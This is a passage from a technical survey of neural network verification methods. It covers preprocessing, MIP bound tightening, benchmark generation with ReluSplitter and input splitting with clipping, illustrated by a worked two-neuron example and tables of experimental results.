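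The result looks somewhat better when Marabou also uses a rule for choosing which phase of a neuron to explore first. With that rule, adding iterative propagation raised the number of SAT answers from 105 to 109 and of UNSAT answers from 461 to 465. The version with iterative propagation solved fewer queries than the other until about 500 seconds of running time, and more after that. Differences of a few queries could be chance, but the pattern over time is what one would expect from a technique that takes a large, fixed amount of time up front.

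If a network has 300 unstable neurons and every attempt runs out of time, one preprocessing pass with a two-second limit per neuron takes 600 seconds of processor time, or 75 seconds on eight cores. In a separate test on 120 queries with 32 cores, Wu and colleagues varied the time limit. Longer limits kept fixing more neurons and shortening the search that followed, but above eight seconds per neuron, the extra preprocessing time cancelled out the time saved.

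Marabou 2.0 still includes iterative propagation, but it requires an external LP solver and is off by default. Marabou instead repeats its fast DeepPoly/CROWN analysis during the search, which can find neurons that become stable only after earlier splits. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) presents VeriStable, a verifier based on the same observation that many neurons that are unstable over the whole input region have only one possible phase at an intermediate state of the search. VeriStable detects these neurons at that state, while iterative propagation misses them because it runs once, before any split. Wu and colleagues suggested running it again after every split, but their experiments used it only as a preprocessing step.

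### Pruning and training

The rewrites described so far do not change the answer to the query. Replacing a stable neuron with a linear function also preserves the network's output at every input in the region, though not necessarily outside it. Pruning and special training methods can make verification easier too, but they produce a different network.

Pruning removes neurons that contribute little to the output. Most pruning methods choose these neurons by heuristics and do not bound how much the output can change, so a proof about the pruned network does not extend to the original. Such a proof is enough if the pruned network is the one deployed.

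Some pruning algorithms call Marabou to prove that pruning changes the network's output by no more than a chosen margin. Proofs about the pruned network can then carry over to the original. Suppose a pruned version of the example network provably stays within 0.5 of the original over the whole square. If a solver proves that the pruned output stays below 2.25, the original output must stay below 2.75. A counterexample to the pruned network still needs a check on the original, because it may come from the pruning error. A larger margin permits more pruning but makes the property on the pruned network stricter. Verified pruning itself needs solver runs, so it makes most sense when the user has many properties to check on the same network.

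Training can reduce the number of unstable neurons before any query exists. The usual method adds a penalty for unstable neurons to the training loss. Researchers have used such penalties to speed up the verification of classifiers since 2018. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, train neurons to behave consistently around each input. They report fewer unstable neurons and tighter bounds on three image datasets, and their networks remained verifiable at larger perturbation sizes where networks trained with other methods did not.

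Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, explains how ordinary gradient-based training can include a penalty for unstable neurons. Interval bounds are built from weighted sums and the function max(0, z), just as the network is, so a training program can compute how each weight affects the bounds in the same way as it does for the output. This takes one more forward pass per step. Tsay uses this to penalise the number of unstable neurons or the total width of their bounds. A third penalty applies to the gap between the network's true output and the limit that an LP relaxation gives at the training points.

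In Tsay's experiments, the penalties reduced the time to solve the resulting mixed-integer programs by up to four orders of magnitude, with competitive accuracy. These programs were optimisation problems in which the networks stood in for complicated functions, not verification queries. The solver has to find the exact optimum in such problems, while a verifier can stop as soon as its bound proves the property, so verification may have less to gain.

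Changing a network to make its neurons stable can also change whether a property holds. If the first neuron of the example became z1 = x1 + x2 + 2, it would range over [0, 4] and always be active. The query would have one unstable neuron instead of two, but y could reach 4 and the property would be false. None of these methods helps when the network to be certified is already finished.

### Equivalent networks that are harder to verify

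An exact rewrite can also add unstable neurons. ReluSplitter, a tool that Li and Nguyen (2025) present in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, does this to make hard queries with known answers, which competition organisers need. It takes a query that verifiers can already solve and replaces some of its stable neurons with unstable ones.

Take a stable neuron with input z, and choose a number τ strictly between its lower and upper limits. In its simplest form, the tool replaces the neuron with three others:

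- p = ReLU(z − τ)
- q = ReLU(τ − z)
- r = ReLU(p − q + τ)

At any input, at most one of p and q is positive, and p − q always equals z − τ, so the third neuron outputs ReLU(z), as the original did. But z − τ and τ − z both change sign within the region, so p and q are unstable. The general version multiplies the inputs of p and q by a positive and a negative constant and undoes the scaling in r. This scaling can make some kinds of bounds even looser.

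In the example's smaller region, with x1 in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [−0.5, 0.5], splitting the neurons loosens the bound on y. Before the split, both neurons are active and linear propagation proves y ≤ 2. Splitting each neuron at τ = 0.75, the middle of its range, gives four unstable neurons, each with an input in [−0.75, 0.75]. Intervals still show that the two merging neurons are active. A backward pass with CROWN's default slope of 1 gives y ≤ 3·x1 ≤ 3, which no longer proves y < 2.75. Optimising the slopes gives y ≤ x1 + 1.5 ≤ 2.5, which proves y < 2.75 but is still looser than the original bound of 2.

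Li and Nguyen started from queries that each verifier could solve within one or two minutes and allowed three times as long for the rewritten ones. A larger network may take longer to verify simply because of its size, so they also made a control version of each query with the same number of added neurons but no added instability. The table gives the extra time that ReluSplitter caused beyond the control version, as a multiple of the time for the original query. A value of 1 means that the added instability increased the time by as much as the original run took. The fourth verifier, nnenum, computes the sets of values that each layer can produce.

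| Verifier | ACAS Xu, mean | ACAS Xu, median | MNIST, mean | MNIST, median | MNIST timeouts (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 0.06 | 0.02 | 11.54 | 0.02 | 3 |
| Marabou | 1.59 | 0.32 | 5.82 | 0.73 | 13 |
| NeuralSAT | 0.72 | 0.09 | 5.28 | 0.25 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0.31 | 0.04 | 5.91 | 3.01 | 1 |

The medians are mostly small and the means much larger, because a few queries slowed down enormously while many hardly changed. Li and Nguyen attribute this to trivial queries, which spend most of their running time starting the program and reading files. The added neurons had more effect on queries that took longer to begin with. The timeouts also cap the measured slowdown, which probably understates the effect on Marabou in particular. On two sets of image networks with convolutional layers, 55 rewritten queries timed out for alpha-beta-CROWN or NeuralSAT, and only seven of them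 were settled within a 20-minute limit.

No verifier gave contradictory answers for different versions of the same query, as expected of an exact rewrite, though nnenum crashed on some of the rewritten ones. Marabou solved the MNIST control versions in about 23% less time on average than the originals, even though the control networks were larger and computed the same function. Li and Nguyen suggest that the added layers happen to suit Marabou's heuristics or its encoding, but they did not test this.

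Queries made with ReluSplitter appeared in VNN-COMP in 2025 (in the extended track, according to Kaulen and colleagues) and again in 2026. Marabou did not compete in either year, so there are no competition results for its preprocessor on these queries. The passes described above would probably not undo the rewrite, because they merge equal variables and remove constant ones, and p and q are neither equal nor constant. To recover the original neuron, a preprocessor would have to recognise that p and q are the positive and negative parts of the same quantity, and therefore that p − q is linear even though neither p nor q is.

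## Tightening bounds before a mixed-integer encoding

The mixed-integer programming (MIP) encoding of a ReLU uses the neuron's bounds as constants. Any valid bounds give a correct encoding, but loose ones lengthen the solver's search. Verifiers therefore often tighten the bounds before encoding, which sometimes takes longer than the search itself.

### The big-M encoding

Take an unstable neuron with a = ReLU(z) and l ≤ z ≤ u. The encoding adds a variable t, which may only be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

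- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u·t
- a ≤ z − l·(1 − t)

Setting t = 0 turns a ≤ u·t into a ≤ 0, so a must be 0. Because a ≥ z, z cannot be positive, which is the inactive phase. The last inequality becomes a ≤ z − l, which is always true here because z is never below l. Setting t = 1 turns the last inequality into a ≤ z, so a must equal z. Because a ≥ 0, z cannot be negative, which is the active phase. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) use this argument in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* to prove that the encoding is exact.

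Stable neurons need no extra variable, since a = z and a = 0 are both linear. The name "big-M" comes from using one large number M in place of both u and −l. The encoding is still correct if M is large enough, and it is how Katz and colleagues encoded the queries on which Gurobi timed out.

### How the constants affect the search

The solver starts by letting t take any value from 0 to 1. The result is a linear program (LP), called the LP relaxation. To see what it allows, solve two of the inequalities for t. The first, a ≤ u·t, gives t ≥ a/u. The second, a ≤ z − l·(1 − t), gives t ≤ 1 − (a − z)/(−l). A suitable t exists only if the lower limit is no greater than the upper one:

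a/u ≤ 1 − (a − z)/(−l)

Multiplying both sides by −l·u and collecting terms gives

a ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

CROWN uses this upper line, so the constants in the encoding determine how far the relaxation can deviate from the true ReLU.

Suppose the encoding of the example network uses l = −10 and u = 10 for both hidden neurons. These constants are valid because z1 and z2 always stay within [−2, 2]. The upper lines are a1 ≤ (z1 + 10)/2 and a2 ≤ (z2 + 10)/2. Adding them gives y ≤ x1 + 10 ≤ 11. The interval bounds of −2 and 2 give y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, as with CROWN.

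Neither relaxation proves that y stays below 2.75, so the solver has to branch. It makes two copies of the problem, fixes t at 0 for neuron 1 in one copy and at 1 in the other, and solves an LP for each. With constants of −2 and 2, the inactive copy has a maximum of 2, so it needs no further splitting. The active copy still has a maximum of 3, so the solver splits it on neuron 2, and both parts then have a maximum of 2. This takes five LPs, including the initial relaxation. With constants of −10 and 10, the two copies have maxima of 6 and 7, so the solver has to split both and solves seven LPs, the most that two neurons can require.

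Narrower bounds can also prove a neuron stable, in which case its t disappears from the encoding.

Loose constants affect deep networks most. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, observe that constants from interval arithmetic typically grow exponentially with the number of layers. They also propose rescaling a trained network so that it computes the same function with smaller constants. Rescaling does not tighten a neuron's relaxation. In the example network, halving z1 and doubling the neuron's output weight would shrink the neuron's bounds to [−1, 1], but its largest relaxed contribution to y would be the same at every input. Any gain from rescaling must come from elsewhere, such as the solver's numerical behaviour.

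The big-M relaxation is the tightest possible for one neuron if the solver knows only the range of z. Tjeng and colleagues note that this is no longer true when z is a weighted sum of other bounded variables, as in a network. Tighter encodings exist, but they need more variables or inequalities. Plate and colleagues report that the developers of the tightest single-neuron encoding found no significant speedup over big-M in their own tests, though intermediate versions have done better in some applications.

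### Bounds from LPs and MIPs

Optimisation-based bound tightening finds each neuron's bounds by solving two problems, maximising and minimising z subject to the encoding of all earlier layers. It works forward from the input, and the bounds from each layer become the constants for the next. It can skip the first layer, where interval arithmetic already gives exact bounds, leaving up to 500 problems for an ACAS Xu network.

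The verifier can solve these problems as LPs, letting each t vary between 0 and 1, or as MIPs, restricting each t to 0 or 1. The table shows both for the extra neuron z3 = y − 2.75, whose lower bound is −2.75 in every case. The third column gives the largest a3 that the relaxation then allows, with the first layer encoded using bounds of −2 and 2.

| Method | Upper limit on z3 | Largest relaxed a3 | Binary variable needed |
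|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.25 | 0.94 | yes |
| LP | 0.25 | 0.25 | yes |
| MIP | −0.75 | 0 | no |

The LP narrows the relaxation considerably, but only the MIP removes the binary variable. An LP cannot do better here because it uses the same lines as CROWN. Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* that any method that goes further must account for the binary variables. The joint inequality from partial multi-neuron relaxation does this for a small group of neurons and also gives z3 ≤ −0.75.

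In this example, solving the MIP saves no work overall, because maximising z3 means finding the largest y on the square, which already answers the original query. In a deeper network, the MIPs for early layers are smaller than the query, but those for the last hidden layer contain nearly all of it. Each neuron requires two MIPs.

MIP tightening is therefore practical only with time limits. While maximising z, the solver tracks the largest value it has found at an actual input and an upper limit it has proved, called the dual bound. The dual bound is valid at any moment, so the verifier uses it if the solver runs out of time. The largest value found so far would be an unsafe bound, since a larger one may exist.

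The proved upper bound on z3 is 0.25 after the first LP. It is still 0.25 after three LPs, because the bound for the copy with neuron 1 active has not improved, and it falls to −0.75 after five. The verifier can stop as soon as the bound is 0 or lower, since the neuron is then certainly inactive. Zhao and colleagues build this early stop into their method. They also set Gurobi to discard any part of the final query whose bound already proves the property, because verification only requires determining whether a violation exists, not finding the exact maximum.

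### Progressive tightening

Tjeng and colleagues avoid many LPs by trying cheap methods first. For each neuron, their procedure is:

1. Compute an upper limit with intervals. If it is at most 0, the neuron is inactive, so stop.
2. Compute a lower limit with intervals. If it is at least 0, the neuron is active, so stop.
3. Repeat both steps with LPs.

Once a neuron is stable, its encoding no longer depends on its exact bounds, so tightening them further would not improve the encoding. Similarly, the verifier can drop one of a classifier's labels if the upper bound on its score is below the lower bound on another label's score, because the first label can never have the highest score.

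For z3, intervals give [−2.75, 1.25], so the procedure moves on to LPs, which tighten the bounds to [−2.75, 0.25]. The neuron is still unstable, but the procedure stops there because LPs were the most computationally intensive bounding method that Tjeng and colleagues used in their experiments. The scheme works with any sequence of methods, so a time-limited MIP could follow the LPs.

Tjeng and colleagues measured how much each part of their verifier contributed by removing one part at a time. They used a robustly trained convolutional MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, and each query allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The times are means per image.

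| Part removed | Computing bounds (s) | Solving the MIP (s) | Mean LPs in the search | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.44 | 0.08 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Intervals before LPs | 7.66 | 0.11 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Bounds specific to the query's region | 1.49 | 56.47 | 650 | 0.47% |
| Separate constants for l and u | 4,465 | 133 | 1,279 | 3% |

Skipping the interval step roughly doubled the total time but did not change the search. This is expected if the extra LPs only tightened the bounds of neurons that were already stable.

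In the third test, the verifier computed bounds over the whole input space instead of the small region around each image, so it could reuse them for every image. The initial computation took 3,593 seconds, which is not included in the table, and the average search took about 700 times as long. Reusing the bounds was therefore slower for every image, even without counting the initial computation.

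The last row replaces l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of u and −l. For z3, whose bounds are −2.75 and 0.25, the constants become −2.75 and 2.75, and the largest relaxed a3 rises from 0.25 to 1.5. Most of the added time in this test went into computing bounds, presumably because a weak relaxation in one layer also weakens the LPs for the next.

These figures come from older experiments, which ran on eight virtual processor cores with a 2017 version of Gurobi. Tjeng and colleagues compared their verifier with MIP verifiers that mostly lacked all three features. Speed also depended on the solver, with the full version averaging 3.5 seconds per image with Gurobi and, with the open-source solvers, 19 seconds for Cbc and 36 for GLPK.

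Their other measurements show why the number of unstable neurons matters more than network size. The four networks below are all MNIST classifiers tested with the same limit of 0.1 per pixel.

| Network and training method | ReLUs | Unstable (mean) | Labels ruled out (mean) | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained with LP-based bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 |
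| Large convolutional, trained with LP-based bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 |
| One hidden layer, trained with semidefinite bounds | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but one took almost 40 times as long to verify. The network with 500 ReLUs took longer than the one with 48,064, even though they had similar numbers of unstable neurons. One difference is that the bounds ruled out no labels for the smaller network, so the solver had to consider every alternative label.

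### Including the output constraint

The LPs described so far include only the layers before the neuron. A verifier can also include the later layers and the negated property, much as Marabou's preprocessor propagates bounds backwards from the output.

In the example, adding y ≥ 2.75 to the relaxation forces x1 to be at least 0.75, because y ≤ x1 + 2. Since x2 is at least −1, z1 = x1 + x2 must be at least −0.25, and the same holds for z2. With constants of −0.25 and 2, the upper lines become a1 ≤ (8/9)·(z1 + 0.25) and a2 ≤ (8/9)·(z2 + 0.25). Together they give y ≤ (8/9)·(2·x1 + 0.5), which is at most 2.22. This contradicts y ≥ 2.75, so the answer is UNSAT and no branching is needed. As with the preprocessor, these bounds are valid only for this property.

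Grimstad and Andersson (2019), in *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs*, compared five bound-tightening procedures that differ in what each problem includes. They were mainly interested in optimisation problems with embedded networks, which often restrict the networks' outputs. They first tested the procedures on ten random networks with three inputs and hidden layers of 20, 20 and 10 neurons. The table gives the average looseness of the bounds by their measure, first with an output range too wide to have any effect and then with the output fixed at 0.

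| What each problem includes | Looseness, output unrestricted | Looseness, output fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous layer only (intervals) | 3.66 | 3.66 |
| Whole network, as an LP | 1.94 | 1.91 |
| Earlier layers, as a MIP | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Earlier layers as a MIP, later layers relaxed | 1.26 | 1.24 |
| Whole network, as a MIP | 1.26 | 0.95 |

Only the full MIP benefited much from the output constraint, and it was also the slowest. When the later layers were relaxed, fixing the output narrowed the bounds by less than 2%. The two-neuron example is therefore unusually favourable here, as it was for Marabou's preprocessor.

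### When tightening repays its cost

Grimstad and Andersson then measured tightening and solving times together. Each problem was to minimise the output of one trained network while holding the output of another at a fixed value. They used five problems of each size, with a total limit of 600 seconds per problem. The MIP procedures had one second per bound. Each cell gives the mean tightening time plus the mean solving time in seconds, and the number of problems solved if it was below five.

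| Hidden neurons, both networks | Intervals | LP | MIP, earlier layers | MIP, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.07 + 0.4 | 0.3 + 0.3 | 3.8 + 0.2 | 37 + 0.2 |
| 140 | 0.08 + 3.5 | 0.4 + 1.6 | 7.7 + 1.2 | 84 + 0.5 |
| 220 | 0.2 + 204 (4 solved) | 2.3 + 138 (4 solved) | 96 + 13 | 304 + 16 |
| 320 | 0.3 + 433 (2 solved) | 6.0 + 295 (3 solved) | 196 + 78 | 473 + 69 (3 solved) |

Intervals had the lowest total time at 120 neurons, LPs at 140, and MIPs on the earlier layers at 220 and 320. Grimstad and Andersson suggest that intervals suffice for small networks because Gurobi does its own tightening, which works well at that size. On the largest networks, the MIPs restricted to earlier layers produced tighter bounds than the full MIPs. A full MIP's bounds are at least as tight if it runs to the end, but the solver had only one second per bound and made more progress on the smaller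 problem.

Slow tightening is easier to justify when the user will solve the same problem many times with small changes. In one of Grimstad and Andersson's tests, ten networks modelled the flow from oil wells and through pipelines. For the deeper version of these networks, tightening the bounds by solving full MIPs without a time limit took 10,161 seconds, and solving the final problem then took 5 seconds. A limit of 60 seconds per bound reduced the tightening time to 3,543 seconds but raised the solving time to 57 seconds. Removing the limit therefore adds 6,618 seconds of tightening and saves 52 seconds per solve, so it would take about 127 solves to make up the extra time. With the faster tightening procedures, the solver found no feasible solution within an hour.

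This kind of reuse suits verifying several properties on the same input region. The test by Tjeng and colleagues suggests that, for robustness around many different images, bounds broad enough to cover every image are too loose to be useful.

In *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) studied how the trade-off depends on the network's shape. They trained 96 MNIST classifiers with four architectures and various settings for regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and pruning. For every neuron they computed "strong" bounds with MIPs, allowing up to an hour for each, and "weak" bounds with LPs. They also computed "naive" bounds, which are looser than ordinary intervals because they use one limit for a whole layer and ignore the signs of the weights. For z3, the naive method gives [−6.75, 6.75], while intervals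 give [−2.75, 1.25].

The LP and MIP bounds were usually close. Their relative difference grew exponentially from layer to layer, but even in the worst case, on a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, the LP bound was only about twice the MIP bound. The LPs took much less time, and their running time depended less on how heavily the network had been pruned.

Badilla and colleagues then used the bounds in robustness problems on one network of each architecture, with ten images per network and one hour per problem. The MIP bounds led to the most problems solved exactly. But if a problem also counts as solved when the best solution found is within 1% of the proved limit, the LP bounds did better overall. The results varied with the architecture:

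- On the shallower networks, all three kinds of bound reached the 1% mark, and even naive bounds worked well.
- On networks with two layers of 800 neurons, LP bounds did better than MIP bounds.
- On the deepest networks, MIP bounds did best.

Badilla and colleagues generally recommend LP bounds, but for deep networks they suggest a hybrid, with naive bounds in the first layers, LPs in the middle and MIPs near the end. The one-hour limit excluded tightening time, which favours the MIP bounds, so the case for LPs is probably stronger than these results suggest. However, the sample is small and they ran each problem only once, so random variation in the solver could explain why tighter bounds sometimes gave worse results. The 1% gap is also an imperfect threshold for verification, because a query with a large safety margin can be settled long before the gap reaches 1%, while one with a tiny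 margin may still be open afterwards.

### Rolling-horizon decomposition

Zhao and colleagues make MIP tightening practical in deeper networks by limiting how many layers each problem contains. Their method moves a window through the network. To bound a neuron, it encodes only the last few layers before that neuron and replaces everything earlier with the bounds already computed for the layer where the window starts. The result is sound because those bounds contain every value the earlier layers can produce.

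The window has to be long enough to capture the relations that tighten the bounds. For z3, a one-layer window starts at a1 and a2, each in [0, 2], and gives an upper limit of 1.25, the same limit that intervals give. A two-layer window reaches back to the inputs and gives −0.75. On one difficult query, Zhao and colleagues found that a two-layer window stabilised no neurons in the third and fourth ReLU layers, while a three-layer window stabilised almost as many as the full MIP.

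The experiments used a VNN-COMP benchmark of fully connected MNIST classifiers with 256 neurons per layer. The windows spanned two, three or five layers for networks of three, five and seven layers. The time limit was 30 seconds for each bound and 20 minutes in total for each query. The results cover 85 queries, excluding five on which the software for α-CROWN failed. Every version used Gurobi to solve the final MIP and differed only in how it computed bounds.

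| Bounds from | Unstable neurons (mean) | Width of bounds (mean) | Queries solved | Tightening (s) | Solving (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 634 | 2,028 | 37 | 3.5 | 709 |
| CROWN | 302 | 96 | 62 | 3.5 | 346 |
| α-CROWN | 269 | 54 | 61 | 4.9 | 341 |
| MIP, all earlier layers | 102 | 12.9 | 79 | 121 | 81 |
| MIP, rolling horizon | 102 | 12.4 | 80 | 90 | 65 |

The rolling-horizon version had the lowest total time, averaging 155 seconds against 346 for α-CROWN, and solved 19 more queries, including one that no complete verifier in the competition had solved. The version with all earlier layers produced slightly wider bounds, though they should be at least as tight if it runs to completion. The time limit is probably also the cause here, as in Grimstad and Andersson's tests.

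α-CROWN narrowed the bounds by almost half compared with CROWN and stabilised about 32 more neurons per query, but this saved only four seconds in total and solved one query fewer. A moderate improvement in the bounds may not change the solver's search much.

Under short time limits, intervals, CROWN and α-CROWN solved more queries than the MIP methods, which often had not finished tightening the bounds. Under longer limits, the MIP methods solved more. On an easy query, most of the 90 seconds spent on tightening is wasted.

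The table also gives elapsed times, but these were measured on different hardware. Propagation used one graphics processor, while the MIP methods used 512 processor threads to handle all the neurons of a layer at once. Ninety seconds on 512 threads is up to 13 hours of thread time. On an ordinary workstation, the tightening would take far longer unless the user lowered the limit per bound.

### Graphics processors and current practice

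MIP tightening has not become standard, even with these improvements. Plate and colleagues used LPs but not MIPs for tightening in their 2025 comparison, because they judged that the MIPs would take more effort than they saved. Tightening is harder still for a neural network that controls a physical system, because the bounds must pass through several time steps, as Sosnin and Tsay (2024) point out in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*. Each step adds another copy of the network to the encoding, so even a shallow controller can produce a deep problem.

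Graphics processors may make LP tightening faster. Simplex, the usual LP method, is difficult to run on them, but it is hard to outperform because it can restart quickly from the solution of a similar problem. The LPs that bound different variables can share the same constraints and differ only in what they maximise or minimise. In *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP*, Blin, Gualandi and colleagues (2026) solve such LPs together as columns of one matrix, improving all the solutions step by step using matrix multiplications. On one test problem, multiplying by 512 columns took no longer than multiplying by 32. They report that the method is faster than simplex-based solvers for some problem sizes, and their case studies include bound tightening for neural network verification.

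Such a method approaches the answer gradually and stops when it is close enough, so a verifier cannot simply take the final value as a bound. If the true LP maximum is 3 and the method stops at 2.99, using 2.99 would be unsound. A safe bound comes from the multipliers that the method computes for the constraints, because any non-negative multipliers give a valid limit. In the example, the best multipliers for the two upper lines are both 1, which gives y ≤ 3. Suppose the method stops at 0.9 instead. The lines then cover nine tenths of y, and the limits a1 ≤ 2 and a2 ≤ 2 cover the rest:

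y ≤ 0.9·(x1 + 2) + 0.1·4 ≤ 3.1

The bound is slightly looser than 3, but it is valid apart from rounding errors.

Other verifiers skip the LPs and pass propagated bounds straight to the MIP solver. According to Ladner and colleagues, alpha-beta-CROWN still did this for smaller networks in 2026, with bounds from α-CROWN. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the propagated bounds took only five seconds to compute but left more than twice as many unstable neurons as MIP tightening did.

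A MIP solver can also help a verifier without solving the query itself. Zhang and colleagues gave Gurobi-style MIP encodings to an off-the-shelf solver with branching switched off, so that it only generated cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that could involve neurons from any layer and the phase variables t. Meanwhile, a graphics processor ran branch and bound and used the new inequalities in its bound propagation. The combined verifier was the first to solve every query in the oval20 benchmark, in under five seconds on average. On the harder oval21, it verified twice as many queries as the best tool in VNN-COMP 2021.

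Tightening can continue during the search, when each part of the query has a smaller region or fewer undecided neurons. Kaulen and colleagues describe Clip-and-Verify, a 2025 addition to alpha-beta-CROWN that narrows the hidden-layer bounds during branch and bound and removes areas that cannot contain a counterexample. Its developers report that it more than halved both the problem size and the total running time when verifying neural Lyapunov functions, which are used to prove that a controlled system is stable.

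## Splitting the input domain

If a verifier cannot prove a property on the whole input region, it can split the region into smaller boxes and try to prove it on each. As with any split, this saves time only if the boxes become easy to prove faster than their number grows.

### The loop

In Li and colleagues' version of the branch-and-bound loop for alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier keeps a stack of unproved boxes, which at first holds only the original region. In each round it bounds a batch of boxes, discards those it has proved, splits each of the rest in half along one input, and puts both halves back on the stack. It returns UNSAT when the stack is empty. It also searches the boxes for counterexamples, which can be easier to find in a small box, and returns SAT if it finds one.

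On the whole square of the example, linear bounds give y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, which does not prove that y stays below 2.75. The verifier therefore cuts the square at x1 = 0. In the right half, z1 and z2 both lie in [−1, 2], so each upper line becomes a ≤ (2/3)·(z + 1):

y ≤ (2/3)·(x1 + x2 + 1) + (2/3)·(x1 − x2 + 1) = (4/3)·(x1 + 1) ≤ 8/3

This is about 2.67, which is just low enough. In the left half, z1 and z2 lie in [−2, 1], and the same calculation gives y ≤ (2·x1 + 4)/3 ≤ 4/3. Two subqueries therefore prove the property, or three counting the first attempt on the whole square.

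Both neurons are still unstable in both halves, so the improvement comes entirely from tighter lines. The gap between the upper line and the ReLU is widest at z = 0, where it equals −l·u/(u − l). For the range [−2, 2] the gap is 1, and for [−1, 2] or [−2, 1] it is 2/3.

Further cuts also make neurons stable. If the verifier cuts the square into four equal squares, only one of the two neurons is unstable in each. With sixteen, eight squares have one unstable neuron. The other eight have none, so linear propagation is exact on them.

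### Choosing the dimension

The simplest rule cuts the input with the widest range at its midpoint. It takes almost no computation, but it doesn't depend on the network, so it may cut an input that hardly affects the output. In the example, both inputs have the same range, so the rule doesn't determine which one to cut.

Li and colleagues generally prefer a rule based on the linear bound the verifier has just computed. If the bound has coefficient c_i on input i, that input's score is |c_i|·(u_i − l_i), and the verifier cuts the input with the highest score. For the bound x1 + 2, the scores are 2 for x1 and 0 for x2.

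The score only estimates the improvement. Halving an input's range lowers the maximum of the old linear function by half the score on one side of the cut and leaves it unchanged on the other. The verifier then recomputes the bounds, and the score does not account for the effect of the new lines. In the example, x2 has a score of 0, but cutting at x2 = 0 also proves the property. The new bound in the upper half is y ≤ x1 + x2/3 + 4/3 ≤ 8/3, and the lower half has the same maximum. Cutting x1 is still better, because if the required limit were 2.5 instead of 2.75, it would leave only one half unproved, while cutting x2 would leave both.

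A sampling rule evaluates the network at points in the box instead of relying on bounds. One such rule moves one input across its range, keeps the others fixed, and counts the neurons that change phase. Each evaluation is fast and shows the network's true behaviour at that point. In the example, moving either input across its range makes both neurons change phase, so the count is again tied. Sampling does not affect soundness here, because a bad choice of dimension only lengthens the search.

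The choice of which input to cut matters more when the bounds are weak. If the verifier uses only intervals, cutting x1 never proves the property, however many strips the verifier makes. The strip that touches x1 = 1 still contains every value of x2, so the intervals allow both z1 and z2 to reach 2, and the upper bound on y stays at 4. Cutting x2 works because a strip of width w gives y ≤ 2 + w. The proof needs w below 0.75, which repeated halving achieves with four strips of width 0.5.

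| Bounds | Cuts | Boxes in the final proof | Boxes bounded in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x1 once | 2 | 3 |
| Linear | x2 once | 2 | 3 |
| Intervals | x1 only | never succeeds | no limit |
| Intervals | x2 only | 4 | 7 |
| Intervals | longest edge, ties to x1 | 7 | 13 |

### Growth with the number of inputs

Halving each of d inputs once produces 2^d boxes, which is 32 for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and about 10^236 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. A verifier does not have to halve every input in every box, since it stops splitting a box once it has proved the property there. Each split also achieves less when there are many inputs. If a neuron has weights of equal size on n inputs with equal ranges, halving one input's range narrows the neuron's range by a fraction 1/(2n), which is 25% for two inputs, 10% for five and 0.06% for 784.

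Only the inputs that vary within the region need splitting, so the network can be large. This suits neural controllers, whose input is often a few numbers describing the state of a physical system. Proofs about such systems usually cover several time steps, and splitting only the initial state may leave the later states poorly bounded. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) let the verifier split the intermediate states too, and combine this with splits on the controller's neurons.

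### Clipping away the part already proved

Plain input splitting uses the linear bound only to check whether it proves the property on the whole box. But a bound that fails on the whole box may still prove the property on part of it. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) removes that part before continuing.

In the example, y ≤ x1 + 2 proves the property wherever x1 is below 0.75, which leaves only the box with x1 in [0.75, 1] and x2 in [−1, 1]. In this box, z1 and z2 both lie in [−0.25, 2], the same range that the LP with the condition y ≥ 2.75 gave earlier. The new limit on y is therefore again 2.22, which proves the property without a split. Unlike the LP, clipping only reuses a linear function the verifier already has.

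Zhou and colleagues call this version relaxed clipping. In general, the unproved inputs satisfy a linear constraint g_1·x_1 + … + g_n·x_n + h ≤ 0. To find the new upper limit of an input with a positive coefficient, the verifier sets every other input to the value that leaves the most room:

x_i ≤ (−h − sum over j ≠ i of the smallest value of g_j·x_j)/g_i

For a negative coefficient, the same expression gives a lower limit. The result is the smallest box containing all the unproved inputs, and computing it takes O(n) operations. If a violation must satisfy several output conditions at once, each condition adds its own constraint.

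The verifier then evaluates its stored linear bounds for the hidden neurons over the smaller box, which is much faster than propagating the bounds again. For a network with layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, Zhou and colleagues put the times at 0.3 seconds per box for evaluation and 10 seconds for propagation.

If a box still needs cutting, clipping removes more after the cut than before it. Suppose the unproved inputs in the square are those with x1 + x2 ≥ 0.5. Clipping the whole square leaves a box with both inputs in [−0.5, 1] and an area of 2.25. If the verifier cuts the square at x1 = 0 and then clips each half, the left half shrinks to an area of 0.25 and the right half to 1.5, for a total of 1.75.

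### Complete clipping

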